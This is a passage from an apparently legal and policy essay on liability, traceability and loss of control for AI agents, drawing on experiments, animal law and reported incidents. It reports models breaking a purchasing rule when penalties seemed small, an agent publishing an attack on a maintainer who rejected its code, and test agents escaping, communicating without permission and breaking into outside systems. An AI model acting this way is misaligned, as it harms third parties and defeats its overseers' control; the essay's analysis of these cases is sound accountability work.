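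But cheating carried no penalty in either task, so the experiments don't show whether people would write more careful instructions if they might have to pay. Delegation also doesn't always make behaviour worse. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, and groups reached a shared goal more often when agents acted for them. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

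### Agents that know about a penalty

AI agents themselves might respond to their principals' liability. The closest experiment to a test of this concerns fines for breaking a regulation. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as the purchasing assistant of a simulated company. A regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified toner cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified toner $2,800. When the rule was stated as a plain order with no mention of a penalty, ten of the models obeyed it every time.

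The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still always obeyed, but Gemini 3 Flash's rate of obedience fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini returned to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of a daycare centre where parents collected their children later after it introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

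A simpler explanation is that the models weighed the expected penalty. The models that were told about the small fine were also told that the authorities hardly checked, because the experiment changed the size of the fine and the chance of an audit together. A model that weighs the expected penalty would break the rule more often after learning this, just as a principal would after learning that victims seldom trace agents. Under either explanation, telling an agent about its owner's liability could backfire if the liability is small or unlikely.

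Other information had a larger effect. When an employee cited a deadline and the prompt stated the rule neutrally with the small fine, none of the twelve models obeyed more than 9% of the time. When the models were told that another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92%. In 96% of violations, the model's stated reasons mentioned the rule, so a supervisor who read them would usually have noticed the violation.

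*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports equally uneven effects. A warning meant to deter cheating cut it from 95% to 43% in Kimi K3 but had no effect on models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The paper suggests building safeguards into the agent's environment instead of its instructions. An owner who expects to be held liable would therefore do better to restrict the agent's access than to warn it about a possible lawsuit.

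### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have told agents that their principal would owe damages to a victim, or made the people supervising agents bear the losses. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had 199 mock jurors divide the fault for harm involving generative AI, including cases where the user has no money. The results bear on what a principal might expect in court, but not on how much care the principal takes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor their systems. A direct test of liability should measure whether it has this effect on monitoring.

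Participants could each start with €20 and use an agent to collect prices from a set of simulated websites. Some sites would contain a stray password to another participant's account, and an agent that used it would destroy €15 of that person's money. Suppose agents use the password 20% of the time without supervision and 5% of the time if the participant spends €1.50 on supervision. The experimenters would assign participants at random to no liability, negligence or strict liability.

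Under strict liability, the model predicts that participants with €20 will supervise, since this costs them €2.25 on average instead of €3. Those who start with €5 will not, since supervision would raise their expected cost from €1 to about €1.68. A third group, also with €20, could pay 25 cents to run the agent under a false name, which would cut the chance of being traced to one in ten. Hiding without supervising would cost them only 55 cents on average, so the model predicts that all of them will hide. Many probably wouldn't, given how far participants in the other experiments have departed from such predictions. The share who did would be the first direct measure of how strongly liability pushes people to hide.

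The experimenters should record which permissions participants grant, how long they read the logs and when they stop the agent, because accidents alone would be too rare to compare. Half the participants could write full instructions and the other half could set only a goal, to see whether liability makes people more specific. The agent could follow a script at first, since the experimenters can't set in advance how often a real one will misbehave.

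Experiments should also vary the agent's error rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses people paid by a company to check an AI's work, and describes earlier theory in which keeping them attentive can cost much more as the AI improves. Suppose a checker catches half the errors. If the AI makes ten errors per hundred tasks, checking prevents five. If it makes one, checking prevents an average of half an error per hundred tasks, so a bonus for correct work has to be ten times larger to reward the same effort. Even if a company is liable for a rare but enormous loss, its staff may therefore have little reason to check carefully.

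### From students to businesses

Small stakes probably exaggerate how much care people take without liability. Participants in Jena bought prevention in half of their decisions although they didn't have to, but it cost about 17 cents. A company that has to spend $6,000 a year to protect strangers is more tempted to save the money. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the most anyone could earn by lying was 60 cents. With larger sums, people may lie more readily, or they may lie less because they are more afraid of the consequences.

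The reliance on student participants is a smaller limitation than it might seem. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which people who cheated at die rolls were also more likely to dodge fares or deceive customers, and in which laboratory tax games matched the behaviour of real taxpayers fairly well. Differences between conditions are therefore more likely to carry over to businesses than the exact percentages. Businesses also make decisions in groups, and Wu and Bayer cite experiments in which people felt less responsible for dishonesty when they acted in a team. A firm might therefore behave worse than its employees would alone. It might also follow the economic model more closely, because it can pay someone to do the calculations.

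Laboratory participants know the rule, the odds of an accident and how much they would have to pay, while the owner of the bicycle shop knows none of these. The experiments therefore assume that people expect to pay, and test whether this makes them take more care. The sessions are also short. Angelova and colleagues saw no trend over ten rounds, but an owner may stop reading the logs after the agent has worked for six months without trouble.

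An insurer or a company that hosts agents could study this over a longer period. It could randomly vary the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, and compare the permissions customers grant and how often they open the logs. The stakes and the businesses would be real, but the results would leave out customers who hide, or who refuse insurance.

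## Whether deployed agents can be traced to a person

In the liability experiments, the researchers fixed the odds that someone would have to pay for the harm. For deployed agents, those odds depend on whether a victim can connect records held by several companies to trace an agent's act to a person.

### The records that lead to a person

The dental practice starts with its own server log, which records the time and internet address of the login. Anyone can look up which internet provider or hosting company an address belongs to, but only that company knows which customer was using it at the time. The customer's account leads to a payment, and the payment leads to a bank that has checked the payer's identity documents, as anti-money-laundering law requires.

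If the agent uses a model that runs on another company's servers, that company's records offer another way to trace it, because the company logs each request against an account with a payment behind it. But Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that a victim has no efficient way to use these records. If an agent gets into a dental practice's server, for example, the practice can see what the agent did but not whose model it used. The model company has the whole session in its logs but can't tell which of its many sessions reached that server.

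| Record | Who holds it | What it connects | If the owner runs an open-weight model on his own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The victim | The act to an internet provider or host | Unchanged |
| Internet or hosting account | The provider or host | The address to a customer | An internet contract, but no hosting account |
| Model account | The model company | The agent's instructions to a customer | Missing |
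| Accounts the agent uses, such as email | The platform | The act to whoever signed up | Unchanged, if the agent uses any |
| Payment record | Payment companies and banks | A customer to a payer | Only for the internet contract |
| Verified identity | The bank, or anyone else who checked documents | The payer to a legal name | Only through the internet contract |

Police can compel each company to hand over its records. In the United States, a private victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order disclosure. Each step requires legal work that may cost more than the victim lost, and companies delete old logs.

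Even a large technology company can struggle to trace an agent to its operator. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. According to Chocron and colleagues, it became clear whose agent it was only when the two investigations connected, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI.

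They accept that ordinary investigations can solve individual cases, but argue that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them. They compare this to the public catalogue of software flaws, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, the American standards agency that adds details to the entries got through 45% more of them than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind.

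An owner who runs an open-weight model on his own machine has no account with a model company. The dentist's practice can still trace the agent to the bicycle shop, because the address in its log leads to the shop's internet contract. But there is no record outside the shop of what the owner told the agent to do, and no company can cut off the agent's access to the model. If the address doesn't identify anyone, the practice has no other way to trace the agent.

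### When several firms' agents work together

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for tying each AI action to a human principal. They compare it with know-your-customer rules, which require banks to tie transactions to identifiable people. To show how hard such tracing could become, they tell a story about a household assistant that copies itself to speed up a home network.

The assistant is a version of Claude. Its copies consult a service that runs on a GPT model, coordinate with the Alexa system that manages the house, and work with cheap open-source Qwen agents that probe the router and nearby networks. The Qwen agents consult MeshBoost, a mapping service with its own AIs. Together they produce a faster connection that partly runs through a defence contractor's network, which one or more of the agents entered with default passwords.

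In this story, the network address leads the FBI to the right house, but the investigators can't establish who sent the agent that approved the connection. In one version that the three authors suggest, a stranger in another state was using a GPT model to build a network of hijacked devices, and its Qwen agents tricked an innocent Claude. In another, nobody meant any harm, and MeshBoost's AI wrongly gave assurances that the routers were open to the public. The homeowner is a victim in the first version and perhaps slightly careless in the second.

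If lawmakers extended Germany's rule for a van and its trailer to agents, the contractor could claim from the homeowner without settling this. But the homeowner would then pay for a stranger's scheme, with little chance of recovering the money, and would have good reason to avoid agents that work with other people's agents.

### What agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It is based on public documents and letters to the developers, and does not include tests of the agents' behavior. Only four developers sent substantive comments.

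A program that visits a website, such as a browser, sends a label with its name. Anyone can copy a label, so a website that wants to check it also needs to know which addresses the real program uses. Only seven of the 30 agents had stable labels and address ranges that their developers published. Six used labels like those of the Chrome browser and home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

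ChatGPT Agent was the only agent to sign its requests. A website can check each request's digital signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature identifies only the company, but the company can name the user, so a victim can link the two sets of logs.

Developers also have reasons unrelated to liability for disguising their agents. Many websites block automated visitors, so an agent that passes for a person can do more for its user. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant.

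Users inherit these decisions from developers. A shop owner who wanted an identifiable agent because he was worried about liability could have chosen from seven of the 30 agents, or only one if he insisted on signatures. Ten of the 30 offered detailed records of the agent's actions, which he would also want if he had to defend himself.

More encouragingly for tracing, nearly all the indexed agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a handful of companies have much of the evidence. But the index stops at the end of 2025, just before OpenClaw and similar agents that people run on their own computers became popular.

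### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The best-documented case of an anonymous operator is from February 2026, when one of those agents, called MJ Rathbun, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the code. The agent then looked up his past work and wrote a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but that finding the computer it ran on was impossible in practice.

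Nobody had to prove their identity to set up the agent. OpenClaw requires no registration when it runs on the user's own machine, and Moltbook, a social network for agents that this one had used, requires only an unverified X account. Shambaugh worked from the agent's public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which showed that it had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This was good evidence that a machine was doing the work, but it didn't identify the machine's owner.

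The operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports that the operator had run the agent on a virtual machine with its own accounts and had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything it did. The operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, often telling it to answer people itself, and left it running for six days after the attack.

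Tracing the operator was probably possible. GitHub would have had records of the account's connections, the model providers had customer accounts, and a court could have ordered them to disclose this information. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location, which he kept to himself to avoid a witch hunt. A volunteer with a few days to spare could not identify the operator, but the police perhaps could have. For most victims of small harms, an operator whom only the police can trace is in practice untraceable.

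The operator's anonymity also hid the facts that would decide their liability. A court that applied negligence would need to know what the operator had told the agent and when, and only the operator could provide that information. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He can't be more certain because the operator may have invented their account, including the file of instructions that gave the agent its personality.

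Shambaugh asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and said he wasn't upset. He got an explanation, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive after he asked for it to be shut down. This is consistent with the fall in hit-and-run crashes after California gave licences to immigrants without legal status, since in both cases people were more willing to come forward when doing so carried less risk. If Shambaugh had threatened to sue for defamation, the operator might well have stayed silent. But an operator who had expected such a lawsuit from the start might have read the agent's posts before they went out.

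### Putting identifiers on agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. The ID contains a unique identifier and information such as the company that runs the system, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started this one.

In their example of a scam, a user's agent starts several sub-agents, run by different companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company requires an ID from each caller and stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and the company that runs it identifies the user. In the home-network story, links like these would show who had started the agent that approved the connection.

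Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit from IDs, since the police could probably have found the scammer through internet addresses with more time and effort. IDs also create a new danger, because someone could attach another person's ID to his own agent, and the innocent user might struggle to prove what had happened. They therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence and recommend limited experiments, mainly for agents that move money or contact people.

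The scheme is weakest for agents that people run themselves, with no company behind them. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for these people, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But a Let's Encrypt certificate proves only that its holder controls a web address and doesn't identify the holder. With a similar service for agents, the bicycle shop's agent could use websites that require an ID, but the dental practice still wouldn't know whose agent it was.

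People disagree about whether an agent's ID should lead to a person at all, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists this as an open question. Chan and colleagues would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps let only the authorities see it. A workshop proposal published by AI Frontiers relies on pseudonyms that tie an agent to a responsible legal person without disclosing that person's identity in every transaction. Privacy matters to honest operators too, because a shop that identifies itself to every site its agent visits shows its competitors which prices it is watching.

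None of this is in general use. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, where identifying agents was a recurring theme and tracing delegation between them was the subject of an exploratory session. Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, says in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the government doesn't yet have a unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across its agencies.

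Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no advance registration. The police, or a platform's abuse team, put something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number in a message. They then ask the model company to search its logs for that number in a narrow window around the time it was placed. A match identifies the session and the account. In the researchers' tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection. If an operator filters what the agent reads, the method instead uses features of the content that the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes the agent worse at it.

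This method would have suited the matplotlib case, because the agent kept reading and answering comments for days. It suits the dental practice case less well, because the intruder was gone by morning. The names of the deleted files might serve the same purpose, if the model company still had its logs and agreed to search them. The method doesn't cover agents whose models run entirely on their operators' own machines.

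### Checking who the customer is

A log search ends at an account, which leads to a person only if someone has checked who opened it. China has built the most ambitious system for these checks. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for participating organisations, described it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* shortly before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026.

A person proves their identity once, with a face scan, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry passes on a reference number but no name to the State Information Center, another government body, which links the number to each agent that the person registers. Websites can check that a verified person stands behind an agent but can't find out who it is. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to get the number from the center and then the name from the ministry. He and colleagues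 concede that nothing technical stops a state that controls both bodies from combining their records at any time.

The system gives victims no way to find the principal themselves. The dental practice would have to persuade an authority to investigate a few thousand dollars' worth of damage. If the shop were in another country, the practice might not get an investigation at all, because He and colleagues expect countries to refuse some of each other's tracing requests.

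Registration is voluntary. He and colleagues write that a person accepts accountability for an agent when they link it, and that someone who never links an agent is not responsible for it. Under that rule, the prospect of liability is a reason not to register. The pressure to register comes from services that refuse unregistered agents, so its strength depends on how many services refuse them.

They also expect a market in verified accounts, because every real-name system has produced one. One person who passes the check can register any number of agents, including agents that somebody else controls. If one of those agents causes damage, an investigation leads to a real person who did not run it and probably can't pay.

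In most countries private companies would have to do the checking, and there is good evidence on how reliably they do it. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to establish who the real owner is. To test whether firms comply, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries in 2011 and 2012. They posed as customers who ranged from harmless consultants to corrupt officials and people who might be financing terrorism, and each email asked for a company whose owner would remain confidential.

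Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. According to Sharman, in *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, an American radio journalist had the same experience on a small scale when a firm in Belize insisted on the checks and one in Delaware supplied a company without asking any questions.

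Mentioning the rules or the penalties for breaking them in the emails did not make firms more likely to ask for documents. Firms asked for documents much less often when the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers only solicited offers, so some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. American states also didn't require these firms to identify owners at the time, so part of the result reflects a standard that wasn't law there. The tax havens may have done better because many of them license and inspect such firms.

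Identity checks on people who run AI agents have to be nearly universal to work. If 22% of hosts asked for nothing, a customer who approached three at random would have a better than even chance of finding one of these. Checks at most hosts would therefore mainly identify customers who weren't trying to hide. Large model companies are easier to supervise because there are few of them, but many more firms rent out computers on which customers can run open-weight models.

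A host's customer may be a shell company. The host can then confirm that the company's registration is genuine without learning which person owns it.

### Turning unidentified agents away

Websites and payment companies could refuse agents that nobody has vouched for. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa and Kinexys, a J.P. Morgan payments business, are among the companies testing "know your agent" checks on payments. Payment companies are well placed to do this because they already have to identify their customers, and an agent that buys things has to go through a payment company.

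These checks would not have helped the dental practice, since the shop's agent bought nothing and logged in with a valid password. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, warns that some agents work inside the customer's browser and may be impossible to tell apart from the customer. He would turn away agents without a signature, but also limit what any visitor can do, through spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible, and a way to undo actions. If the practice's server had required a second confirmation before deleting a folder, the practice might have kept its appointment book without knowing whose agent had logged in.

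Refusing agents can also backfire, because if websites block every agent that identifies itself, developers will build agents that pass for people, as some already do. Websites that want agents to sign their requests have to offer a benefit to agents that do. Chan and colleagues suggest a milder alternative to refusal, in which services admit agents without an ID but limit how much they can do.

### Whether liability creates the trail

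None of these agents was traced because of the threat of damages. Hugging Face learned whose agent had attacked it because OpenAI was investigating its own test, and the matplotlib operator came forward after a friendly request. Users contribute little to the records that make tracing possible. Internet providers, hosts, model companies and banks keep those records for billing or security, or because a law requires it, and developers decide whether an agent signs its requests. User liability mostly depends on agents already being traceable, and it may even make them harder to trace, since users can gain by hiding.

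Liability can still make agents somewhat more traceable when their users are already easy to find. An established company that expects lawsuits has reason to choose an agent that keeps detailed records and to find out which employees are running agents on its network.

Liability could make agents traceable if it fell on the companies that hold the records. For example, a host could be required to pay for the harm a customer's agent did whenever the host could not give the victim a verified name. Victims can find the host from the agent's network address. In the hospital example, an unsupervised agent does $20,000 of expected harm a year, so an identity check that might cost a few dollars would save the host up to that much. Germany's new rule for rental scooters works in much the same way.

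The rule's effect would depend heavily on what counted as a verified name. If any genuine identity document satisfied the law, hosts would accept people who had lent their names to someone else, and the hospital would be suing a person with no money. If the host also had to pay whenever the named customer couldn't, it would check its customers much more carefully, but it might also refuse the bicycle shop. The rule would reach only hosts that courts can force to pay. The firms that sold anonymous companies operated in most of the world, and customers could deal with them by email.

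When an owner runs an open-weight model at home, the internet provider is the only company left that might trace the agent to them. It usually knows who pays for the connection, but it can't easily tell an agent's traffic from a person's. If providers had to pay for harm done by their customers' agents, they would have to inspect what all their customers do online, and few legislatures would want that.

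## Agents whose principal has lost control

A victim who finds an agent's owner has someone to sue. The owner can usually switch the agent off too, but sometimes he has lost that ability. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent copies itself to a server the owner can't access and keeps working there after he wipes the office computer. The dental practice knows whose agent it is, and the owner wants to stop it as much as the practice does, but he can't.

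Liability can influence the owner before he loses control of the agent, when he discovers the loss and decides whether to tell anyone, and afterwards, while the agent is still running. A rule that works well at one of these stages may work badly at another.

### Before, at and after the loss

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing control of its agent. The agent would then do $500,000 of harm before the company notices, and another $2,500,000 before other people shut it down. For $10,000 a year, the company could run the agent on an isolated computer with a reliable off switch, which would cut the chance of losing control to 0.1% and prevent $27,000 of expected harm a year.

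If strict liability covers everything an escaped agent does, the precaution saves the company $27,000 a year in expected damages, so the company takes it. If liability ended when the company noticed the escape, the precaution would save only $4,500 a year, and the company would not take it. Excusing people for harm they can no longer prevent removes most of their reason to prevent the escape, even though it may seem fair.

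Under a negligence rule, a court that knew these figures would find a company careless for skipping the precaution and make it pay the full $3 million. But courts can't know them, because nobody has measured how often agents escape. Neither rule would give a company with less than $1 million in assets a financial reason to pay for the precaution.

Suppose a company discovers that its agent has escaped and already done $500,000 of harm. If the company reports the escape, hosts and other companies can shut the agent down after another $100,000 of harm, and the victims learn whose agent it was. Under strict liability, reporting costs the company $600,000. If it keeps quiet, the harm grows to $3,000,000, but the company pays only if someone traces the agent to it. So it expects to save money by reporting only if it thinks the chance of being traced is above 20%. If the agent had already done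 $2,000,000 of harm when the company discovered the escape, reporting would have prevented less harm, and that chance would have to be above 70%.

Lawmakers could reward reporting or punish silence. If the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that someone will trace the agent, silence costs it $300,000 on average. It would then report if the law forgave a little over half of the damages it would owe after reporting, but the victims would bear that loss. It would also report if companies that concealed an escape had to pay a little over $3,000,000 on top of the damages, provided it could pay.

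A negligence rule gives a careful company a better incentive to report that it has lost control of its agent. The company owes nothing for an escape that reasonable precautions failed to prevent, so reporting doesn't expose it to liability, but keeping quiet would be careless and could make it liable for the extra harm. The bicycle shop, with $100,000 in assets, would lose everything by reporting and could lose no more by keeping quiet, so reporting never saves it money, however likely it is that someone will trace the agent.

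Once an owner has lost control of an agent, making the owner pay damages cannot restore that control. The owner may still be able to help stop the agent by handing over logs, listing the accounts it can use or paying for a search. Liability for every further break-in gives the owner a reason to help.

| Rule | Before the loss | When the principal discovers it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability that continues after the escape | Full reason to prevent an escape | Reason to report only if victims are likely to trace the agent anyway | Reason to help stop the agent |
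| Strict liability that ends at the escape | Weak | Reason to announce an escape, or invent one | None |
| Negligence | Reason to take whatever precautions a court would expect | Careful principals can report safely; careless ones have reason to hide | Only for careless principals |
| Any of these, if the principal has few assets | Weak | None | None once the money is gone |

### The break-ins of 2026

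In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems by exploiting software flaws, using weak or exposed passwords, or querying services in ways the services' owners had not intended. According to Johnson, models from other companies, including Meta and Google, have also carried out such hacks.

| Who was affected | When | Who noticed | When they learned whose agent it was |
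|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | Hugging Face, within days | 20 or 21 July |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September |
| Fire records of a New South Wales agency | Probably June | OpenAI, in a review of its models' activity | 1 October |
| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July for two of them; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |

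Hugging Face was the only one of these victims known to have detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions and still did not know which model had driven them. It first tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and so blocked the requests. It used an open-weight model instead. The company also reported the intrusion to the police.

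OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models only on 20 July, a day after a security alert in its network, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It told Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July. The company also found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the services' owners (OpenAI, 2026).

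Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them before it lost control. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed the faults they knew of and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access.

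A negligence case would probably depend on these facts, which are public because OpenAI published them. A developer that expects a court to examine whether it took enough care therefore has a reason to write a vaguer report. Under strict liability, the missed warnings would not affect what the developer owed, so a candid report would cost it less.

In July, OpenAI wrote that it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Before that, it had worked faster without those controls while Hugging Face bore part of the risk, a situation that liability is supposed to correct.

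Anthropic also lost control of its models, though less dramatically. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic didn't learn that it had lost control until at least three months after the earliest break-in.

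The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out, but it told them three days after identifying the incidents and disclosed the incidents publicly three days later. This counts against the prediction that principals stay silent when victims are unlikely to trace the harm to them. However, any damages were likely to be small compared with the harm to Anthropic's reputation if an employee or its testing partner had revealed the incidents later, and the company had just seen a competitor disclose something worse.

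OpenAI was slower to tell Australia. It found the June intrusion into the Medicare portal in August but notified officials only on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this took "way too long" (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). OpenAI sent the alert to a public inbox, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). OpenAI reported that its agents had reached aggregate health statistics and file names but found no evidence of access to patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

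OpenAI therefore took about a day to tell a victim that had already gone to the police, but weeks to tell another when it had no sign that the victim was looking for it. The model would predict that difference. Confusion inside OpenAI as it reviewed months of activity could explain it equally well, and Anthropic quickly told victims who had noticed nothing.

Victims have mostly sought remedies outside the courts. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI published a technical report a month later.

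The first lawsuit came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion. Its central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint, dated 29 September, alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The nonprofit relies on AB 316, a state law that bars defendants from blaming the AI, to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted by themselves. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

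AB 316 may not be enough for the nonprofit to win, because it still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, much as prosecutors would under the federal hacking statute. Even if it wins, it is an advocacy group suing over a famous case, and its reasons for going to court differ from those of a dental practice with a few thousand dollars of damage.

Some developers have since reduced what their agents can do. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed lesser lapses in October, such as submitting real forms on websites, and cut live web access for its internal tests. Strict liability ought to make developers cut back risky activity in this way, but so could embarrassment, fear of regulation or concern for outsiders.

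These companies could pay for the damage, and most of them came forward, so their cases are not evidence of how a principal would behave if it had no money or could not be identified. They do show that experts with large budgets can lose track of their agents for months, which makes it hard to expect a shopkeeper to do better.

### How long a keeper answers for an escaped animal

Courts dealt with dangerous things getting loose long before there were computers. In American law, the main rule for wild animals is strict liability. Under § 507 of the second Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of accident law, keepers are liable for harm even if they took the utmost care to confine the animal. The rule covers only harm from dangers typical of the species. A keeper is strictly liable if a bear mauls a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over the bear while it is asleep.

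English courts also judge whether an animal is dangerous by its species. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a trained elephant was frightened by a dog and knocked down a booth with people inside. The judge thought this elephant hardly more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a class count as dangerous. Applied to AI, this approach would make liability depend on what a type of model can do, and an owner could not escape it by showing that his own agent had always behaved well.

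In many American states, by contrast, the owner of a tame animal such as a dog is strictly liable only after learning that the animal is dangerous, often because it has bitten someone before. For AI agents, one harmful incident could put many owners on notice, because all copies of a model share the same tendencies. After the publicity of 2026, a developer would struggle to claim that it had no warning.

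Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper, with the same liability, until another person becomes its keeper. A circus that loses a tiger is therefore still liable for harm the tiger does a month later in the next county, and cannot end its liability by abandoning the tiger. Someone who takes in an animal only to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not become its keeper, and so does not take on this liability.

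Both parts would be useful for agents. If the company in the example stayed liable after an escape, it would have the full $27,000 incentive to prevent one. Protecting helpers would let a hosting company isolate a stray copy and preserve it as evidence without becoming liable for it.

Liability for an escaped agent should not follow the German property rule for escaped wild animals. Under § 960 of the German Civil Code, a captured wild animal that regains its freedom becomes ownerless if its owner does not pursue it without delay or gives up the pursuit. That is a sensible way to decide whether a finder may keep the animal. Applied to liability for an agent, the same rule would let an owner end his liability by abandoning the search, just when his help was most useful.

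Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes animal keepers strictly liable for the harm their animals cause, but exempts keepers who took reasonable care if they keep a domestic animal for their work or livelihood. The bicycle shop could ask for similar treatment, because it uses its agent in its business, to update prices. But an agent that escapes the shop's control could do more harm than a loose farm dog, because it can reach any server on the internet.

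Unlike an escaped tiger, which is a single animal that gets hungry and is noticed, an escaped agent could run for years in many copies, so its owner's liability might have no practical end. Insurers would struggle to price this liability. A cap would solve their problem, but if the company in the example owed at most $500,000, preventing the escape would again be worth only $4,500 to it. It might be better to end liability when a particular event occurs, such as a host confirming that it has shut down the last known copy, or a stranger taking control of a copy and becoming its new keeper.

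### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Animal law has also inspired a broader scheme for AI. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them. According to Farrar (2026) in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they borrow their categories from medieval England, where people kept dogs for hunting and protection, tolerated foxes and exterminated wolves.

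A low-risk system with an owner is like a Pomeranian. One example is a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city has to correct such mistakes and compensate anyone they hurt. A riskier system with an owner, such as one that ranks patients in an emergency room, is like a pit bull. It needs closer regulation as well as an owner who pays for the harm it causes.

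Foxes are low-risk systems that nobody owns, such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. Society would mostly tolerate them, though creators could be liable if they knowingly released a malicious model or were extremely careless. Wolves are dangerous systems with no meaningful human oversight and nobody identifiable to answer for them. Weinstock and his colleagues imagine, for example, a network of agents that earn money, write software and create more agents.

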